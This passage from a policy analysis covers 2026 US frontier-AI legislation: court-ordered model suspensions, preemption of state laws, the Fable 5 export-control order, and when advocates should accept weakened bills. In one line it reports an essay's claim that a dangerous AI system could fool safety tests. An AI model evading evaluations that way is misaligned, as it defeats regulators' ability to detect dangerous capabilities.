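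The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim reports, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also barred other federal officials from suspending a model, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending one on the grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

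If Calvin is right, this part of the draft would backfire by leaving the public less safe than current law does. Lawyers can check this claim more easily than most predictions about AI bills, because they can compare the draft with the legal routes that exist today. They would struggle to estimate how much safety the public would lose, since no state court has yet stopped a frontier model on these grounds.

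Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other objections. The revision would resolve the complaint about state courts if it left them free to act. It would not settle whether the Commerce Department should have to go to court first, or how much danger the department should have to prove. Amodei's pacing proposal in November included legal limits on how fast companies use new models to build their successors, which is more ambitious than the leaked text.

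Anthropic's draft defines catastrophe with much the same thresholds as California's AI laws. California uses them to help decide which risks a company must write about, but the draft would use them to decide when the government could act. Officials could not stop a model that they expected to kill 30 people, because that would fall below the threshold.

There is also a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can shut down a company's main product without a hearing could use that power to punish a political opponent or help a competitor. A judge would make this harder. Hashim thought the draft reflected Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch".

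The FRONTIER Act would limit abuse differently. The commerce secretary could suspend a model before a hearing, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would then get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The secretary could also stop a company from training the model or using it internally. Both the Act and Anthropic's draft protect companies from arbitrary orders, but under the draft a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge considered the case.

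The FRONTIER Act would make an order from the commerce secretary the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Critics disliked the same feature in Anthropic's draft. Whether it would make dangerous models harder to stop depends on what officials can do now.

### The Fable 5 order

On June 12, 2026, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Fable 5. Officials were worried about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum.

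The order shows that the federal government could already force a frontier model off the market without a new AI law. A comparison between a federal bill and no new law should therefore include this power in the baseline. A bill that gave the government a slow or narrow power to block models could leave it weaker than it was in June, if the bill also stopped officials from using other powers to do so.

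But export controls are an unreliable safety tool. Congress wrote them to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and Bullock thought using them against Fable 5 might be illegal. The order stopped Americans from using the model only because Anthropic chose to withdraw it completely. A company that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept selling it in the United States, where it could have been just as dangerous. Anthropic also had no hearing before the order took effect.

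Whether the FRONTIER Act would have been an improvement depends partly on how dangerous Fable 5 was. The act would have let the commerce secretary suspend the model for everyone only if the flaw that worried officials could have caused a catastrophe. If the flaw was serious but not catastrophic, the public might have lost a useful precaution. Bullock took no position on whether the order was wise, but argued that a government should not have to improvise its response to such a risk.

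Improvised orders could also make companies less open. A developer that expects officials to ban a model because of a flaw, without a clear standard or a hearing, has a reason to tell them less about flaws. A predictable procedure would weaken that reason, so legal protections for companies could improve safety as well as fairness. But one order is too little evidence to show that companies have become more secretive.

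The June draft included no power to block models, so it would not have replaced these improvised orders. Its rules might have helped officials learn about Fable 5's risks earlier, which could have made a sudden order unnecessary.

### Forecasts and observed effects

No company has had to follow any of these four texts, so Bullock's prediction about lost state laws, Calvin's about court orders and the sponsors' promises of better oversight are all untested. Some have more evidence behind them than others. The wording of a preemption clause is public, and courts have interpreted similar clauses, but no one knows how many AI laws states will pass in 2028.

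During negotiations, criticism persuaded the sponsors of the June draft to narrow its preemption and Anthropic to promise changes to its own proposal. These changes suggest that a weak first draft doesn't have to lead to a weak bill, especially when critics specify the wording they object to, though neither change shows how the bills would have worked in practice.

Attempts to pass a bill have gone less well. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that a committee could not consider the bill until after the November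 elections.

The House was no faster. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. On September 16, ten representatives from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to House leaders to ask for urgent action. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots" in the letter, which is described in U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

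By early December, Congress had passed none of the four proposals. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends at the start of January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. That could improve the chances of a stricter bill, but President Trump can still veto it. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto will favor light regulation. Unless two-thirds of each chamber would override him, a federal law stricter than Trump will accept probably has to wait until his term ends in 2029. The June draft's ban on state laws would have lasted about as long.

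## When is a weakened bill worth accepting?

If a strict federal law may have to wait until 2029, a sponsor who is offered a weakened bill in the meantime must decide whether to take it or hold out for a better one. A simpler version of the earlier ten-year example shows how the choice depends on the circumstances.

Suppose a strong law is worth 100 points of safety and a weak one 10. If legislators reject the weak bill, there is a 30% chance that they will pass the strong one later, so rejecting is worth 30 points on average. If they accept it, they gain 10 points now and another 90 if they still pass the strong law later. If the chance of that is *q*, accepting is worth 10 + 90*q* points on average, which is better than rejecting when *q* is above about 22%.

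Accepting is therefore better unless it cuts the chance of the strong law by more than about 8 percentage points. If the chance after rejection were below 10%, accepting would be better even if it ruled out the strong law forever. If that chance were 60%, accepting would be worse if it cut the chance by more than about 4 points.

Other assumptions change the threshold.

| Situation | Value of rejecting | Value of accepting | Accept if *q* is above |
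|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 30 | 10 + 90*q* | 22% |
| Rejection also brings a 40% chance of the same weak law later | 34 | 10 + 90*q* | 27% |
| Weak law does 10 points of harm until the strong law replaces it | 30 | −10 + 110*q* | 36% |
| Strong law has a 50% chance of coming too late | 15 | 10 + 45*q* | 11% |
| Both laws have a 50% chance of coming too late | 15 | 5 + 45*q* | 22% |
| Weak law is worth only 1 point | 30 | 1 + 99*q* | 29% |

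A harmful law is worth accepting only if it raises the chance of the strong law, in this case from 30% to more than 36%. Whether a law is harmful can depend on which dangers a person cares about. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the June 2026 federal draft would have overridden part of a California law that makes large AI services watermark the images, audio and video they generate. A federal agency would have developed voluntary standards instead. Someone worried about deepfakes could count that as a loss, while someone worried about biological weapons might accept it in return for audits.

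When dangerous systems may arrive soon, a weak law already in force has an advantage over a strong one that may come too late. The weak law loses that advantage if it also takes effect late. The RAISE Act, for example, takes effect about a year and a half after New York's legislature first passed it. A shortage of time is also no reason to accept a weak law that could not prevent a disaster.

The chance of passing a strong law after rejecting a weakened bill is hard to estimate. CSIS found that, through June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice had become law, which suggests the chance is low. But by December, California's next governor had promised to move quickly on stricter rules, so a bill worth accepting in 2025 might not be worth accepting in 2027. It is even harder to estimate how a weak law changes that chance, because the experiments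 on public support and the history of later strengthening support different conclusions.

### Positions on compromise

People who argue about weakened AI bills often disagree about these numbers, even if they never write them down. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, the Effective Altruism Forum essay that supports weak laws but prioritizes strong ones, predicts that weak laws would provide little direct protection. For example, safety tests probably wouldn't catch an AI system capable of killing everyone, because such a system could also fool the tests.

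According to the essay, a weak law is more useful as preparation. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, regulators would first need to know who could build it, and a weak law could give them that information. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection could also reveal frightening behavior early enough for governments to respond. The one drawback the essay mentions is that people who want a ban may confuse some listeners about what they want if they also endorse a transparency bill.

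Critics of the RAISE Act complained that its terms were vague, that the attorney general had too few resources to enforce it, and that its fines were too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib replied that people could make such objections to any law. He argued that most proposed AI bills were much worse than the RAISE Act, so whatever Congress eventually offered would probably be worse too.

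Salib added that Congress could correct any mistake made in accepting a state law, because it could still override the states if they later passed bad or conflicting laws. Eighteen months later, Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and the states have largely copied one another's text, as Salib thought they might. But the argument is weaker for a federal law that overrides the states, because the states can't undo it.

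The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, doubts that anything less would save humanity. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) worried that most laws meant to keep people alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". It expects politicians to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI wrote that many advocates privately agree but give the public a weaker message that can't motivate such drastic action.

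This objection applies more to how people argue for weak bills than to the bills themselves. An advocate can support an audit requirement and still say that audits won't prevent extinction. MIRI has backed partial steps, such as asking governments to prepare the means to halt AI development before they decide to use them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises a Senate bill that falls well short of a worldwide halt, partly because it would help the government understand what advanced AI can do.

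*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive* argues that leaders should change what the public considers reasonable instead of adapting to it. It criticizes researchers who called for regulation but later settled for ethical guidelines and industry standards, and asks why AI should face weaker rules than food. The criticism applies best to voluntary measures. It applies less well to a weak but binding law such as SB 53, which the state can enforce.

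Some critics would reject a modest bill even if no stronger law could ever follow. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported OpenAI's warning that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, seemed simply to require a study of a project's effects on the environment. In 1972 a court extended it to private projects that need public approval, and opponents of new housing have since used lawsuits under it to delay construction. SB 53 is unlikely to expand in the same way because it doesn't let neighbors or business rivals sue over a safety framework.

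A policy analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Safety advocates complain about empty paperwork too, but conclude that the law should demand more. Companies also fear that a modest law will grow stricter, which is a reason for people who want strict rules to accept it.

These critics also object that safety laws can slow innovation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made this objection to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before deploying them. Slower innovation doesn't by itself make a safety law backfire, but a legislator who values innovation can reasonably deduct points for it from the weak law's 10.

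### What refusal costs

California had no frontier AI law in force for the fifteen months between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. Such delays matter more as AI improves faster. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked AI companies to agree immediately on a slower pace that outsiders could verify.

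The sponsors wrote that coordinated efforts of this kind were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their warning is a reason to act early, but it also suggests they did not expect the laws they had negotiated to be enough.

Rejecting a weakened bill does less harm when other laws are already in force. A state that rejects its first frontier AI bill is left with no such law, but advocates who reject a federal bill with preemption keep the existing state laws, which the states can go on improving. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports Leicht's opposing argument that waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would use up valuable time.

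Congress could avoid this choice by handling safety rules and preemption separately. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that a federal bill does not have to settle every question about federal and state authority. But some legislators support the safety rules mainly to get preemption, and a bill without it may lose their votes.

Advocates who refuse a weakened bill can also lose credibility. Salib was puzzled that writers would warn of AI disasters killing thousands or millions of people and then oppose a bill aimed at preventing them. A legislator who sees this several times may conclude that the warnings were not serious, or that no bill would satisfy the people making them. When a group of House Democrats said the June draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", Bullock asked which bill would. He wanted critics to help improve the draft or introduce a serious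 alternative.

MIRI thinks compromising would endanger its reputation more than refusing to. It accepts that being blunt may lose it some invitations in the short term, but expects to remain known for saying what it believes. That approach may suit an organization whose main job is to persuade people. A sponsor who needs votes for next year's bill has more to lose by being left out.

Advocates can reduce the damage by explaining what would change their minds. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but offered to work with the sponsors on the preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases. It endorsed the bill after they narrowed the clause. Representative Scott Peters instead supported the first draft so that Congress could develop a better bill, he said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The same revision followed both tactics, so it doesn't show which one worked.

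Bargaining over the FRONTIER Act continues. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Groups would be wise to read that text before endorsing the bill, since much of the dispute over the June draft was about its wording.

A third drawback is that officials may act without a law, as President Trump did in June 2026 when he created the voluntary system for testing frontier models. Transformer quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, as calling it "egregious" that the administration was classifying details of how the system would work. Another commentator, Dave Kasten, asked how much the government would learn about models that companies use only internally. Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

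*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* says the White House has blocked model releases "opaquely and unpredictably". Bullock expects more of these improvised decisions if Congress passes nothing. They could be too harsh, but they could also be too lenient, for instance if a president wanted a company's support.

But unpredictable orders can also improve the chances of a better bill. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that these orders have increased both parties' interest in legislation. Companies that fear sudden bans also have a reason to offer more in exchange for clear rules.

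### Clauses that protect a compromise

Sponsors who accept a weaker bill can ask for clauses that make it less likely to backfire. In a federal bill, the most valuable clause is often one that makes the federal standard a floor, so that states can set stricter ones. The federal minimum wage works this way. Congress left it at $7.25 an hour for more than 15 years after 2009, but many states set higher minimums.

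In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg proposes a federal floor for AI risks Congress is best placed to handle, such as threats to national security. States could then try different ideas at the same time, instead of relying on a single regulator to find the best one.

A federal floor gives companies little reason to support the bill. They would still have to follow every stricter state law, and avoiding those laws may be the main thing they want from Congress.

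If sponsors have to accept a ceiling, they can give it an expiry date, as the June draft did, but this protects the states only if Congress lets the ceiling expire. Congress also set a three-year limit in 1998, when it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access. It then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Sponsors also need to decide which parts of the law expire. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. If an AI law's safety duties expired along with its preemption of state law, the public could lose useful federal rules before the states had replaced them. A safer expiration clause would apply only to the preemption.

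Officials with rulemaking power, such as those in New York's oversight office, can fill gaps in a law without going back to the legislature. Bullock notes that the Illinois law grants no explicit rulemaking power, so its audits will depend on general phrases in the statute. Even officials who have this power may not use it, and courts may limit it. In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. Bullock therefore wanted the June draft to state what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor, instead of leaving the Commerce Department to work it out.

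A law can also pressure reluctant officials by setting a strict default. In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to write standards for treating hazardous waste before burial. If the agency missed its final deadline, a ban on burying the waste would take effect automatically, which gave the industry a reason to want the standards finished. An AI law could similarly suspend preemption until the regulator had issued its rules. Officials could still meet the deadline with weak rules, so the law would also need to set a minimum standard.

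A scheduled review makes legislators look at a law again. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a detailed recommendation to Congress on federal AI oversight within 360 days, but Congress could ignore it. Congress used a stronger procedure to close military bases. In each of five rounds between 1988 and 2005, an independent commission drew up a list of closures that took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. This overcame members' reluctance to vote to close bases in their own districts. An AI law could treat an expert panel's proposed updates the same way. But legislators may not want to give up that much control. Congress has since refused several Pentagon requests for another round of base closures.

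Finally, a sponsor can promise to withdraw a bill if other legislators remove named parts of it. No sponsor of the recent frontier AI bills appears to have made this promise publicly. Public Knowledge's conditional support for the federal bill is similar, but an outside group can withdraw only its endorsement.

Campaigners can credibly threaten to refuse a weak bill when they have another possible way to get a stronger law. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy law before California voters, who might have approved it. He offered to withdraw it if legislators passed an acceptable bill by the end of June. They passed one on the last day, and the governor signed it within hours.

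Few sponsors of AI bills have an alternative like that. Opponents will also find it hard to believe that a sponsor who has called the danger urgent would rather have no law than a weak one. If Wiener had promised to withdraw SB 53 if it lost its audit requirement, the threat might have saved the requirement. But if the threat had failed, keeping the promise would have left California with no frontier AI law, and Illinois with one fewer statute to build on when it added its own audit requirement.
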